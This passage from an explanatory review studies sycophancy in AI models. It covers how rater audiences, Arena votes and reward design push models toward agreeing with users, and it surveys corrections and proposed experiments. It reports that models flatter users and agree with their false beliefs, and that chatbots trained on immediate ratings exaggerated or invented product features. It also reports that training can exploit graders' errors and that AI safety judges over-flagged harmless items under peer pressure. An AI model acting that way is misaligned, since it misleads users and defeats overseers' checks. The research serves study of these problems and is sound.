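Some votes reward plain errors. Surge AI, a data-labelling company, describes an Arena vote for an answer that treated a 9-inch round cake pan as equal in size to a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, which has nearly twice the area. It disagreed with 52% of the 500 Arena votes it checked. The company sells an alternative to volunteer voters, so its overall figure warrants more caution than the cake pan example.

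### Tuning a model for votes

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised an Arena score of 1417, enough for second place. The announcement, reproduced in Willison's *Llama 4*, attributed the score to an "experimental chat version", which was not the model people could download. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena's operators said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference", and they changed their rules.

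The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the customised model wrote longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons, and that the released version ranked 32nd. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* page places the released model 15th of 101 on a capability index at the time. The customised version fell in Arena's ranking when Arena adjusted for style and tone.

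heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports that Meta told The Verge it experiments with all kinds of versions. The rules had not specifically forbidden customised entries. Meta did not explain how it had optimised the model, so the episode does not show that it trained the model on votes. Arena's analysis measured tone, not whether the model agreed with users' mistakes more often. The case is good evidence that a developer can gain votes through a model's manner, but only suggestive evidence about sycophancy.

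A developer can also use votes to choose between finished models. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta privately tested 27 variants on Arena before the release of Llama 4. Choosing the most popular variant is like best-of-N selection applied to whole models instead of single answers. Several of the study's researchers work for Cohere, whose models also compete on Arena.

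Arena's *Our response* disputes how much private testing helps. It puts the advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says the advantage disappears as new votes arrive. New votes correct the score of a variant that won by luck. But if a variant won because it was more ingratiating, new voters would probably like it for the same reason, and its score would stay high.

Training on votes can also improve a model's results. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from 0% to 70%, its win rate on a test drawn from Arena-style prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Part of that gain could be real skill at the questions Arena's visitors ask. The researchers did not examine whether the model also became more agreeable. Arena, then called LMArena, told visitors that their preferences had already changed how developers train models and which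 ones they release.

### How sycophantic are current models?

How sycophantic a model appears depends heavily on the test. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) cites earlier studies in which models dropped their first answer for the user's 58% of the time in one test and agreed with users' false claims 64% of the time in another. It also notes that two well-known tests, SycEval and ELEPHANT, ranked the same models in opposite orders. Google's Gemini was the most sycophantic on SycEval and the least on ELEPHANT.

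The two tests measure different behaviour. Yang and colleagues used SycEval to count how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back. Part of ELEPHANT checks whether a model excuses people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, which may sometimes reflect a reasonable disagreement with Reddit. It is a better sign of sycophancy if a model is given each side of the same dispute and tells both people that they were right. A model might do this even if it keeps its correct answers to arithmetic questions when users push back.

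Most tests also access models through an API, the interface programmers use. In an app, the model may have different instructions and a memory of the user's earlier conversations. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* reports that the mode of access makes a difference to sycophancy, so a low score through an API does not guarantee a low score in the app.

Developers have revealed little about how much live feedback contributes to training. OpenAI did not publish how heavily it weighted thumbs-up and thumbs-down data in the GPT-4o update, the weightings Meta published are for an experiment, and Anthropic's training summary does not break down its preference data by source. Even a perfect test of sycophancy would therefore not show how much of the behaviour came from live approval.

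### Users who dislike flattery

Many users find sycophancy annoying. For *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025 on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. People complained about replies that praised every question before answering it. One user tested ChatGPT with deliberately weak business ideas, and it supported them all. Others compared its answers with those of rival models, or wrote instructions to make it more critical.

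The researchers searched for words associated with sycophancy, so complaints were likely to be common in their results. They also found people who wanted affirmation, especially those who were isolated or coping with trauma. A developer who averaged the two groups' ratings might please neither. A model that learned to tell the groups apart, like the one Williams and colleagues trained, could flatter only the people who welcomed it.

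*The Social Sycophancy Scale* found that people seemed to welcome enthusiastic engagement with their views but disliked excessive deference. Training on user approval could therefore remove obvious grovelling but leave the warmer validation that users enjoy.

OpenAI's plan to emphasise long-term satisfaction would help if people come to resent answers that pleased them at first. The evidence that they do is mixed. Han and colleagues found that people whose share of hearts on their first day was 10 points higher had 8% better odds of still using Meta's chatbot in the second week. This is only a correlation, but it suggests a reward based on whether people return might favour much the same cheerful replies. In the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, people kept rating the sycophantic system as more helpful than the neutral one.

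In the Claude ratings, approval was low among people who had acted on the model's words and regretted it, but above average among those who had adopted a false belief. Asking for ratings later would catch more of the regret, but people who still hold a false belief, such as that nails grow after death, have no reason to lower their ratings.

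## Can raters be shielded from their audience, or the reward corrected afterwards?

A developer can try to stop audiences from influencing raters, correct the labels or the reward afterwards, or use AI judges instead of people. What works depends on whether raters prefer answers that agree with the user out of shared belief, kindness or a wish for approval. The table shows how changes to label collection would affect each kind of rater. Most entries are predictions, because researchers have tested few of these changes on real preference labels.

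| Change | Rater shares the false belief | Rater wants to be kind | Rater wants approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger rates instead of the user | Helps if few strangers share the belief | Little effect | No effect on pressure from an employer |
| Nobody can trace a rating to the rater | No effect | No effect | Helps |
| The rater cannot see the user's opinion | No effect | Helps, unless the answers reveal it | Helps, unless the answers reveal it |
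| Instructions put correctness first | Helps only if raters can check facts | Helps | Helps if reviewers apply the same standard |
| Raters come from more varied groups | Helps if the belief is rarer among them | Little effect | Dilutes pressure from any one workplace |
| Raters learn what happened to the user | Helps if the outcome exposes the error | May help | No effect |

### Strangers, secret ratings and hidden opinions

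Independent labelling keeps a user with a false belief from grading the correction, but a stranger may misunderstand what the user needs. In the earlier example, users who believed that nails grow after death chose the answer that agreed with them 80% of the time, while strangers chose it 36% of the time. Suppose one prompt in ten contains a false belief like this, and strangers make the better choice 44 percentage points more often on those prompts. If they do more than about five points worse than users on the other prompts, the labels get worse overall.

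A developer could have strangers rate answers to prompts that contain a checkable claim, and have users rate the rest. Users could also write a note about their circumstances for the stranger to read. But the note might persuade the stranger to side with the user, as one-sided accounts of disputes may have done with some observers in the study by Isley and colleagues.

Keeping ratings secret addresses only raters' wish for approval. Employers on the hiring platform were franker in private than in public, but secrecy can also protect favouritism, as figure skating suggests. A data firm could limit that risk by showing reviewers how often a rater misses factual errors on test items, while hiding the rater's other choices. Raters would then gain nothing by trying to please a reviewer on close judgements about tone.

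Hiding the user's opinion from raters makes it harder for them to please anyone, because they don't know which answer agrees with it. Medical trials use the same idea. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) point out in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* that the clinicians who assess patients often do not know which treatment each patient received, since their expectations could affect the assessment.

In the fingernail case, the rater would see a neutral question about whether nails grow after death. The developer would also have to remove phrases such as "you're right" from the answers, and the rater could no longer judge whether a correction was tactful. This would not work at all for many personal questions, such as those about a quarrel, because the user is asking about their own view of it.

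The closest evidence comes from models that answer questions, not from raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the user's message. Inappropriate agreement rose by 7 percentage points on average, while a profile of someone else made little difference. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. An AI judge that reads such a profile might have the same weakness.

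### Asking for correctness

An instruction to put correctness first gives a kind rater permission to choose the blunter answer. If reviewers follow the same instruction, it also changes what a rater must do to please them. It does little to help raters who do not know the facts. The people who called sycophantic replies "objective" in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues would presumably have thought they were following the instruction.

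Giving raters a correct reference answer should help more. Guerra and colleagues tried this with four small AI models, which rated answers from 1 to 5. Without the reference, the models rated correct answers 3.91 on average and wrong ones 2.32. With it, the averages were 4.90 and 1.60, so the gap more than doubled. But someone has to write the reference answers, and questions such as how to handle a quarrel rarely have a correct answer.

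Bhattacharjee and colleagues also suggest recruiting more representative raters, who may better express people's dislike of unwarranted validation. Community Alignment's international raters did show the weakest preference for agreement, though their varied backgrounds may not be the reason. Representative raters would still share misconceptions that are common everywhere. On the same assumptions as before, if half of all people believed the fingernail myth, these raters would choose the agreeing answer about 53% of the time.

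### Rating after the consequences

A user who has just read a reassuring answer can only guess what will happen if they follow it, and the answer influences that guess. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose in *RLHS* to collect the rating after the rater learns what happened. Waiting for real consequences would be slow and sometimes harmful, so they simulate the consequences with a language model.

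Their main test simulated an online shop. A chatbot could see the specifications of three products, but the customer had to ask about them. For instance, the customer might need a television with 8K resolution when none of the three had it. Another language model played the customer and decided whether to buy. It then compared two conversations, either immediately or after learning whether the product met the requirement. The researchers collected 11,000 comparisons for each task and trained small Llama models on them.

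Each decision's score measured its value to the customer. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so the best possible score was 1. Training the chatbot on immediate feedback made simulated customers more satisfied but their decisions worse, because it learned to exaggerate or invent good features. Training it on feedback given with hindsight improved both satisfaction and decisions.

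The researchers then had 200 people use chatbots trained in these two ways.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two chatbots about equally right after talking with them, so thumbs-up ratings would not have shown which one misled them.

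This is better evidence about false claims than about sycophancy. On a separate sycophancy test, where lower is better, the model scored 0.685 before training, 0.700 after training on immediate feedback and 0.667 after training on hindsight feedback. The training labels also came from a simulated customer under no pressure to please anyone. Seeing the outcome can correct a rater who was fooled by the answer, but it would not remove a rater's desire for a supervisor's approval.

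The simulated outcomes don't have to be fully accurate. Liang and colleagues argue that the simulator's mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot told the customer, so the chatbot can't earn a better rating by encouraging those mistakes. But the outcome does have to expose the chatbot's error, which is easier with a television's resolution than with the fingernail myth. The researchers also expect a simple simulation to work poorly when consequences unfold over many stages, as they probably do with most relationship advice.

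### Finding the harmful labels

A developer who already has a biased dataset can look for the labels that do the most damage. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, start with a small set of comparisons that they trust. For each training label, they estimate how the reward model's error on the trusted set would change if that label counted slightly more:

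influence of a label = −vᵀ H⁻¹ t

Here v is the rate at which the error on the trusted set changes with the reward model's parameters, and t is the same rate for the error on the label itself. H is the curvature of the total training error. A positive result means the label makes the reward model worse on the trusted set.

Min and colleagues tested this on 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data, after reversing about 4% of the labels so that the more sycophantic answer won. Their trusted set contained 171 comparisons in which the preferred answer was helpful and objective. A reversed label had a 71% chance of looking more harmful than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing would give 50%, and other statistical methods gave about 60%. Labels reversed to favour longer answers were easier to find, at 80%.

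The method also found errors in the original labels. People reviewed the 100 labels that looked most harmful and judged 47 wrong, compared with 13 of 100 random ones. That search used a trusted set designed to expose a preference for length, so the result is only indirect evidence about sycophancy. The reviewers judged 38 of the 100 suspicious labels correct, so a developer who deleted all 100 would lose many good ones.

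Influence functions measure a label's effect regardless of why the rater chose it, so they could in principle detect agreeing labels of any origin. But the labels caused by audience pressure may be hard to identify this way. If an audience raises the share of agreeing choices from 48% to 55%, it accounts for about one in eight agreeing labels, and those may look the same as the rest.

The trusted set must also come from people the audience has not influenced. If the experts who label it answer to the same supervisor as the raters, the supervisor's taste will become the method's standard. Min and colleagues found that 50 trusted comparisons could be enough, but the method worked less well when the comparisons came from a different dataset. Computing the influence scores is easier than obtaining a suitable trusted set, and takes about 11 hours for 100,000 labels.

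The researchers also used the scores in a simulation to bring a less skilled rater's choices closer to an expert's. Coaching real raters this way would make the expert part of their immediate audience.

### Changing the mix of claims

Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose sorting the data by whether the user's claim is valid, then changing the weights so that the labels do not favour agreement where users need correction. This is meant to keep a model from learning that agreement is rewarded in general.

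Suppose agreeing answers win 70% of comparisons when the user is right and 40% when the user is wrong. If four users in five are right, agreeing answers win 64% of all comparisons. Weighting the two cases equally reduces this to 55%. A reward model that cannot reliably tell whether the user is right would then have a weaker preference for agreement.

The same adjustment can backfire if raters like agreement most when the user is wrong. Chatbot Arena's voters favoured validation especially strongly for invalid moral claims, so giving those claims more weight would strengthen the preference for agreement. A developer needs to know how raters chose within each group before changing the weights.

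Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on rebalanced data. Rebalancing also requires deciding which claims are valid and which answers endorse them. Their AI grader does both, and it matched the majority verdict of three of the researchers on 275 of 299 examples. That is accurate enough for an audit, but training a model against the grader would require more accuracy, because the model could learn to exploit the grader's mistakes.

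### A penalty for agreement

A developer can leave the labels alone and subtract something from the reward when an answer agrees with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues derived a penalty that stops training from increasing such agreement while changing the resulting model as little as possible:

corrected reward = reward − λ × A

A is 1 if the answer agrees with the user's false belief and 0 otherwise. The penalty for a given prompt is

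λ = max(0, ln(W₁ / W₀) / β)

As before, W₁ and W₀ are the average weights of agreeing answers and corrections, and β is the optimisation pressure.

In the worked example, the hypothetical audience gave agreeing answers a reward advantage of 0.20, and at a β of 10, this raised agreement from 30% to 76%. The formula gives a λ of 0.20, which cancels the advantage and keeps agreement at 30%.

That does not undo all of the audience's influence. Without the audience, training would have reduced agreement to 16%. A penalty of 0.28 would also reduce it to 16%, but to calculate that penalty, the developer would need to know how raters choose when nobody is watching.

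When answers differ in quality, the average rewards alone do not determine the penalty. In the earlier case, nine in ten agreeing answers were plausible and the tenth was absurd. Agreeing answers had a lower average reward than corrections, but the formula still gives a penalty λ of 0.30 at a β of 1 and 0.39 at a β of 10. If the developer calculated the penalty for a β of 1 but trained at a β of 10, agreement would still rise from 30% to 52%.

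The penalty lowers the reward of every agreeing answer by the same amount, so it doesn't change how much likelier a plausible agreeing answer is than an absurd one. It also preserves the relative probabilities of different corrections. Shapira and colleagues prove that, among all models that agree with the false belief no more often than the base model, the model trained with this penalty is closest to the one ordinary training would produce.

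Calculating a separate penalty for each prompt would take a lot of computation and might not work on new prompts, so the researchers also derive a single penalty for all prompts that contain false beliefs. This penalty prevents agreement from rising on average, though agreement can still rise on some prompts if it falls on others. They test neither version, but they cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy in best-of-N selection.

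Both versions need a reliable way to detect false beliefs and the answers that agree with them. Suppose the detector in the worked example misses a fifth of the agreeing answers, perhaps because they endorse the myth only by implication. These answers keep their full reward advantage. With a λ of 0.20 and a β of 10, agreement rises to 50%, and about two thirds of the agreeing answers are now ones the detector misses. Even an unlimited penalty would leave agreement at 39%, above its starting point.

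The detector may also err in the other direction and mistake gentle corrections for agreement, in which case the penalty will favour harsh ones. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that neutrality is hard to distinguish from soft endorsement, and that training may exploit a detector's systematic errors.

### Rightful agreement suffers too

Fein and colleagues tried to remove unwanted preferences from trained reward models. They ran each model on contrasting examples, such as long and short correct answers to the same question, and used the difference in its average internal activity to find a direction in its internal representation. They then removed the part of the representation that lay along that direction before the model calculated its score.

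This worked well for some simpler biases. In the older DeBERTa model, the correlation between an answer's length and its reward fell from 0.61 to 0.07. The five reward models' average accuracy on a standard benchmark fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

When Fein and colleagues tried to correct sycophancy in reward models, they could not reduce agreement with users' wrong answers without also reducing agreement with their right ones or causing other problems. They conclude that the models represent agreement with the user in much the same way as useful signs of a good answer.

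That is understandable, because a user who suggests an answer may well be right. A reward model that ignored all suggestions would be less sycophantic, but it would also lose useful information. Shapira and colleagues' proposed penalty avoids this problem by applying only when the user is wrong, so it depends heavily on the detector. Fein and colleagues tested only a simple correction, and more elaborate training might better separate agreement with correct suggestions from agreement with wrong ones.

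### What an AI judge's instructions reward

An AI judge has no career to protect. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) points out that language models do not experience approval or embarrassment as people do, so any conformity must come from what they have learned or their instructions. Those instructions can unintentionally favour agreement.

For their experiment with AI judges, Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading rubrics for values such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The supportiveness rubric rewarded answers that "validate" the user's views and penalised those that challenged them. Another rubric required the judge to treat users as the authority on their own situation.

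After training, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.88% under the rubrics that emphasised these values and 36.93% under the opposite rubrics, a gap of 2.95 points. Supportiveness had the largest gap, at about 6 points. A judge with neutral instructions produced 37.89%, so emphasising the values added about 2 points and suppressing them removed about 1. Developers should avoid rubrics that reward validation, but rewording the rubrics left most of the inappropriate agreement in place.

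Explicitly condemning sycophancy is not always enough either. *From Constitutions to Control* broke Anthropic's principles for Claude into 329 criteria, had three models rank answers according to the principles, and used 89 of the criteria to predict each model's rankings. The resulting reward is a weighted sum of scores, so a developer can see what it favours. Gemma's reward favoured sycophancy, while the weight on sycophancy was near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS.

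The researchers then added a penalty for sycophancy to the reward and trained the models to imitate the answers that scored highest. They tested each model by asking it to rate the same piece of writing for a user who liked it and for one who disliked it. Stronger penalties substantially reduced the difference between the two ratings. The improvement carried over from poems and maths solutions to arguments, which the training had not included.

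Some of the difference remained, partly because the AI grader scored sycophancy imprecisely. The researchers also fitted a version in which undesirable behaviour could not have a positive weight, and got similar results. This constraint would have prevented Gemma's reward from favouring sycophancy.

Their grader compared each answer with new ones that the model wrote after the researchers had removed the user's opinion from the prompt. The comparison was needed because a model may agree with a user for good reasons. A model that praises a poem only when the user likes it is probably being sycophantic. This is a more convincing way to detect sycophantic agreement than searching for flattering phrases, but the model must write extra answers for each one the grader scores.

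A reward made of named criteria is also less able to pick up a bias that none of the criteria describes. When the researchers altered labels to favour gender-stereotyped job recommendations, models trained with ordinary reward models reproduced the bias, while those trained with the criteria-based reward changed little. An audience's preference for agreement may be harder to keep out, because the reward could pick it up through legitimate criteria such as warmth.

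All these models learned from a fixed collection of answers. The study did not test models that write new answers throughout training, which have more opportunity to find answers that fool the grader.

### AI judges shown other people's votes

An AI judge can have something like an immediate audience if its prompt includes other people's opinions. In one test in *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024), the prompt states that between 60% and 90% of people prefer a particular answer. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, repeated this test with newer judges and always attributed the majority's support to the worse answer. They called a judge biased if they could be confident that the claim changed more than 5% of verdicts, beyond the share that changed when they sent the same prompt again.

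None of the five language models from 2026 was biased by this standard, compared with one of two from 2024. But five of eight typed decision models were biased. These models return a probability for each option instead of writing text. They cost about a thirty-seventh as much as the 2026 language models, which makes them attractive for labelling millions of answers. They were even more sensitive to tone. When the better answer had an emotional tone, a typical model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%.

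Individual votes can also sway AI judges. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, asked six open models to decide whether content was safe. Each model then saw the same message from six imaginary colleagues. On average, the models wrongly flagged 56.5% of harmless items when the colleagues abstained and 87.5% when they all called the item unsafe.

Combining the six models' votes made the results worse. The majority wrongly flagged 43% of harmless items when the colleagues abstained and 100% when they gave the wrong answer. As with human raters, a majority vote can strengthen an influence that all the judges share.

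Hu and Qu's models were mostly small and a year or two old, and they classified content instead of comparing answers. When colleagues said "unsafe", the models followed them about 75% of the time, compared with only 17% when colleagues said "safe". The pressure therefore pushed the models mainly towards caution, and it might have less effect when it favours a lenient or agreeable answer.

Guerra and colleagues had six AI models rate the same answers to factual questions with and without seeing the views of six imaginary people. Mistral's ratings tended to be higher when those people were right and lower when they were wrong. Gemma, Llama, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini showed the opposite pattern. The analysis did not account for whether each answer matched the people's views, so it does not show which models were conforming.

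Guerra and colleagues suggest that a judge could rate the answer before seeing the discussion, then report whether seeing it changes the rating. *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024), a survey of the field, recommends hiding majority opinions from the judge altogether. Hiding them is easy with an AI judge because the developer controls everything in its prompt. The user's opinion is harder to remove because the judge often needs it to understand what the user is asking.

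## How could the audience effect be measured in preference data?

Researchers could measure the audience effect by showing every rater the same answers, randomly choosing whose labels others can see, and counting how often each group prefers the answer that agrees with the user. Researchers have not yet run this experiment. It would be easier to control than a comparison of sports matches with and without spectators, because an empty stadium may change how the players play as well as how the referee judges.

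### The same answers, with and without a watcher

Suppose researchers give a large group of people a general-knowledge quiz that covers misconceptions such as the one about fingernails. They then ask people to write messages to a chatbot about things they got wrong, without revealing the right answers. The researchers have already prepared a mixed pair of answers for each misconception. For each message, they randomly assign either its author or a stranger to choose between the two answers.

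The author later receives the winning answer, and everyone learns the facts when the study ends. In the private conditions, nobody can find out who made the choice. In the visible conditions, the author sees the rater's name and can write back. The researchers also vary whether strangers know the author's opinion by showing them either the original message or a neutral question about whether nails grow after death. The outcome is the share of mixed pairs in which the agreeing answer wins. The results in this table are invented.

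| Who chooses | Who can see the choice | Does the rater know the author's opinion? | Agreeing answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger | Nobody | No | 40% |
| Stranger | Nobody | Yes | 44% |
| Stranger | The author | No | 39% |
| Stranger | The author | Yes | 48% |
| Author | Nobody | Yes | 63% |

The two answers should differ mainly in whether they agree with the user. On a scale used by Blank and colleagues, an answer scores 0 if it contradicts or corrects the user's view and 1 if it explicitly affirms that view. Praise and a warm tone do not count as agreement unless they endorse the view itself. Researchers could pair an answer that scores 0 with one that scores 1 and is similar in length and warmth.

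### What each comparison isolates

Raters who agree out of kindness should do so even in the private conditions. Strangers in the example chose the agreeing answer 40% of the time when they did not know the author's opinion and 44% when they did. Nobody could trace the choice to them, so a wish for approval is unlikely to explain the four-point difference. Some strangers might have treated the author's opinion as evidence, so the researchers should check that the gap also appears among those who got the quiz question right.

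Measuring audience pressure requires comparing two differences, because an audience can also make people more careful. Among strangers who knew the author's opinion, visibility raised the agreeing answer's share from 44% to 48%. Among strangers who did not know it, and so had no view to conform to, visibility lowered the share from 40% to 39%. The difference between these changes, five percentage points, is the effect of knowing the author's opinion on how raters respond to visibility.

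To measure self-agreement, the researchers would compare authors with strangers who knew the author's opinion, with both groups rating in private. The gap of 19 points (63% for authors against 44% for strangers) would support the conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that author-coupled labelling rewards agreement more. But authors may also dislike being wrong, and unlike strangers, they have no one else's feelings to spare. The quiz can help separate these influences by identifying strangers who hold the same false belief. If those strangers chose the agreeing answer 60% of the time, the shared belief would account for most of the gap. Believers may differ from other people in other ways, so a stronger test would teach a random half of them the truth a week earlier, among other trivia.

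The instructions should not ask strangers to imagine they are the author. *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (2025) describes conversations rated by both users and third parties, where the third parties had to judge as if they were the users. That makes sense for predicting users' satisfaction, but here it would blur the difference between authors' and strangers' ratings.

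For paid raters, the researchers could repeat the visible conditions with a supervisor as the watcher. Some raters would learn that the supervisor prefers supportive answers, and others that the supervisor prefers corrections. If the two groups' choices shift in opposite directions, the raters are following the supervisor's preferences. If both groups favor gentler answers than before, being watched is probably the cause.

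### How many labels it would take

Suppose that an audience raises the agreeing answer's share from 50% to 53%. Researchers commonly want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, called 80% power, and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. With two groups of equal size, each needs this many independent labels:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level, and 0.84 corresponds to 80% power. This works out to about 4,350 labels per condition. *Changing cluster composition in cluster randomised controlled trials* gives the equivalent formula for continuous measurements in medical trials.

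Labels from the same rater are not independent, because some people tend to favor agreement in general. The correction is the same as for raters who share a workplace. If each rater supplies 50 labels and the correlation between labels from the same rater is 0.02, the number of labels needed grows by a factor of 1 + 49 × 0.02, or 1.98.

| Change in the agreeing answer's share | Independent labels per condition | Labels per condition at 50 per rater | Raters per condition |
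|---|---|---|---|
| 48% to 55% | 800 | 1,600 | 32 |
| 50% to 53% | 4,350 | 8,600 | 173 |
| 50% to 51% | 39,200 | 77,700 | 1,554 |

The formula assumes that every rater supplies the same number of labels. *Statistical Considerations for the Design and Analysis of Pragmatic Trials* notes the equivalent assumption for trials, that groups of patients are the same size. If a few raters supplied far more labels than the others, the required sample size would increase.

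Measuring audience pressure takes a larger sample than measuring a single difference, because it is a difference between two differences and the chance errors from all four groups of raters add up. Each group needs twice as many labels, so detecting a three-point effect would take about 69,000 labels in total, less than a third of the 233,319 comparisons in Community Alignment. At two minutes per label and the $28 to $90 an hour that Zhang and colleagues paid, the raters would cost roughly $64,000 to $207,000.

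The correlation of 0.02 is a guess. If it were 0.1, comparing 50% with 53% would need about 25,700 labels per condition. Community Alignment could provide a better estimate before the experiment starts, because it links labels to individual annotators, who made a median of 67 comparisons each. It also includes 2,582 prompts rated by at least ten people each, which would help separate a rater's general leaning from the merits of the answers.

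Labels about the same misconception also resemble one another. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), a study of sycophancy on medical questions, allowed for this when it checked an AI judge against human raters, because its 480 items covered only ten questions. Using the same pairs in every condition removes much of the problem, but an audience may matter more for some misconceptions than for others. If its effect typically varies by 10 percentage points between misconceptions, a study of ten misconceptions would have a standard error of at least 3.2 points, however many people took part. With the 266 misconceptions that Sharma and colleagues compiled, this part of the error would fall to 0.6 points.

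The researchers should also test both conditions, rating in private and rating in view of users, within each workplace. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that separate groups of raters working on separate batches add variation. If one workplace rated only in private and another only in view of users, a difference between the workplaces could be mistaken for an audience effect.

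### What could distort the result

A notice that the author will see the rater's name may suggest that the researchers expect gentler choices. Raters might then choose more gently because they think they are supposed to, which psychologists call a demand effect. To reduce this risk, both groups should see an equally prominent notice, with one group told that the author will see their names and the other that their names will stay private. Each rater should work in only one condition, and most of the comparisons should be ordinary ones. If only one comparison in five were a mixed pair, the study would cost about five times as much as one that used only mixed pairs.

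Raters who drop out could create a false effect even after random assignment. Suppose that raters choose the agreeing answer 50% of the time on average, with or without an audience, but the bluntest tenth choose it only 20% of the time. If that tenth quits after learning that authors will see their names, the average among the rest is 53%. This looks like the three-point audience effect, although nobody has changed their choices. The researchers could guard against it by first collecting some private labels from everyone, then checking whether the raters who quit had judged differently from those who stayed.

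Visitors to Arena vote voluntarily and without pay, and they may care less about approval than contractors who could lose their jobs. Random assignment makes the comparison fair among participants, but the effect could be larger or smaller in another group.

Some raters may have no settled preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measures how inconsistently the same annotator rates prompts on one theme, and treats high inconsistency as a possible sign that the annotator had no real attitude or formed one on the spot. Researchers could check for this by showing raters a few pairs twice, with the order of the answers reversed. Raters who change their choice may be the easiest for an audience to influence, so researchers should report their results separately but also include them in the total.

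The experiment also depends on agreement about which claims are false. Bhattacharjee and colleagues sort claims into seven categories, including partially valid, contested, value-based and unverifiable. Limiting the main test to plainly false claims would avoid arguments about the truth but leave out many personal disputes, where an audience might matter most.

Researchers could avoid this problem by using disputes told from both sides. Yang and colleagues tested models on 1,591 pairs of Reddit posts in which the second post retells the first from the other person's perspective. Raters could read one account and choose between an answer that backs its writer and one that backs the other person. If they judged only the dispute, the shares backing each writer would add up to 100%, for example 70% for the first and 30% for the second. If the shares were 70% and 45%, the extra 15 points would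 show that raters favoured whoever was asking. Some of that preference could come from reading a one-sided account, so the audience effect would be any further increase when the writer can see the rater's name.

Researchers could include authors in this test by asking people, as Cheng and colleagues did, to recall a conflict resembling one of four common scenarios. Authors and strangers would then judge similar disputes.

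### From labels to a trained model

A three-point shift in labels could have a large effect on a trained model or almost none, depending on the quality of the answers and the optimisation pressure. Measuring the effect on a model therefore needs a second stage.

Researchers would train one reward model on the labels from each condition. All the reward models would start from the same point and train on the same answers and ordinary comparisons, so only the raters' choices on mixed pairs would differ. The researchers would measure each model's reward tilt on misconceptions that were absent from the training data, then use each reward model to train a copy of the same language model.

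The language model should initially agree with users about half the time, so that its agreement rate can rise or fall. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, SmolLM3 sided with users' opinions 91.8% of the time both before and after preference training.

Thousands of labels produce only one reward model, and two reward models trained on the same labels can still differ by chance. Researchers would have to train several reward models in each condition, each on labels from a different random selection of raters. They could then check whether the models differ more between conditions than within them.

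Developers often test how well a reward model predicts labels left out of its training. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk warn that this test will not reveal a bias if those labels come from the same affected raters. A reward model that had learned from the choices of raters with an audience could predict their other labels very well. Testing every reward model on the private labels and on known facts would avoid this problem.

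### When a platform changes who can see a rating

Companies sometimes change who can see ratings for their own reasons, which gives researchers a natural experiment. On 12 June 2024, the social network X made likes private. If people had been avoiding liking posts by controversial accounts to protect their reputations, those posts should then have gained likes relative to others. *Hiding Liker Identity Did Not Increase Engagement With Reputationally Risky Content* (2026) compared accounts with high and low reputational risk before and after the change and found no detectable effect in any week.

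X removed only part of the audience, because the author of a post can still see who liked it, according to Michigan Public's *X now hides your 'likes' from other users* (2024). The result suggests that bystanders had little influence on these likes, but it does not show whether people like posts to please the author. The equivalent in labelling would be to hide raters' names from one another but not from the user.

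A data firm might create a better test by no longer telling supervisors which rater made which choice in half of its offices. Suppose the share of raters' choices that favor the agreeing answer then falls from 55% to 50% in those offices and from 54% to 52% in the others. The share was apparently falling anyway, so the estimated effect of privacy is a fall of three percentage points. This estimate assumes that the share would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both groups of offices. It couldn't be trusted if the firm had also rewritten the instructions in the private offices.

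To study such a change, researchers would need each label's date, codes identifying the rater and workplace, the version of the instructions, and the names of the models that wrote the answers. They would also need to know whether the rater wrote the prompt, who could see the rater's choice, and when the rater learned who could see it.

Public datasets are poorly suited to measuring the audience effect. HH-RLHF does not link labels to individual raters. Community Alignment does, but it may contain too few plainly false claims to measure the effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found 375 comparisons involving invalid factual claims in the data from its American annotators. These came from only about 125 choices, because each choice among four answers produces three comparisons.

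### Auditing raters' working conditions

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose an audit framework that concerns the rater's mental state and makes five predictions. They hypothesise that raters under sustained strain come to prefer answers that acknowledge feelings immediately, validate them unconditionally and delay any advice. Such answers need not endorse a false belief, so they would not always be sycophantic.

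| Prediction | What a test needs |
|---|---|
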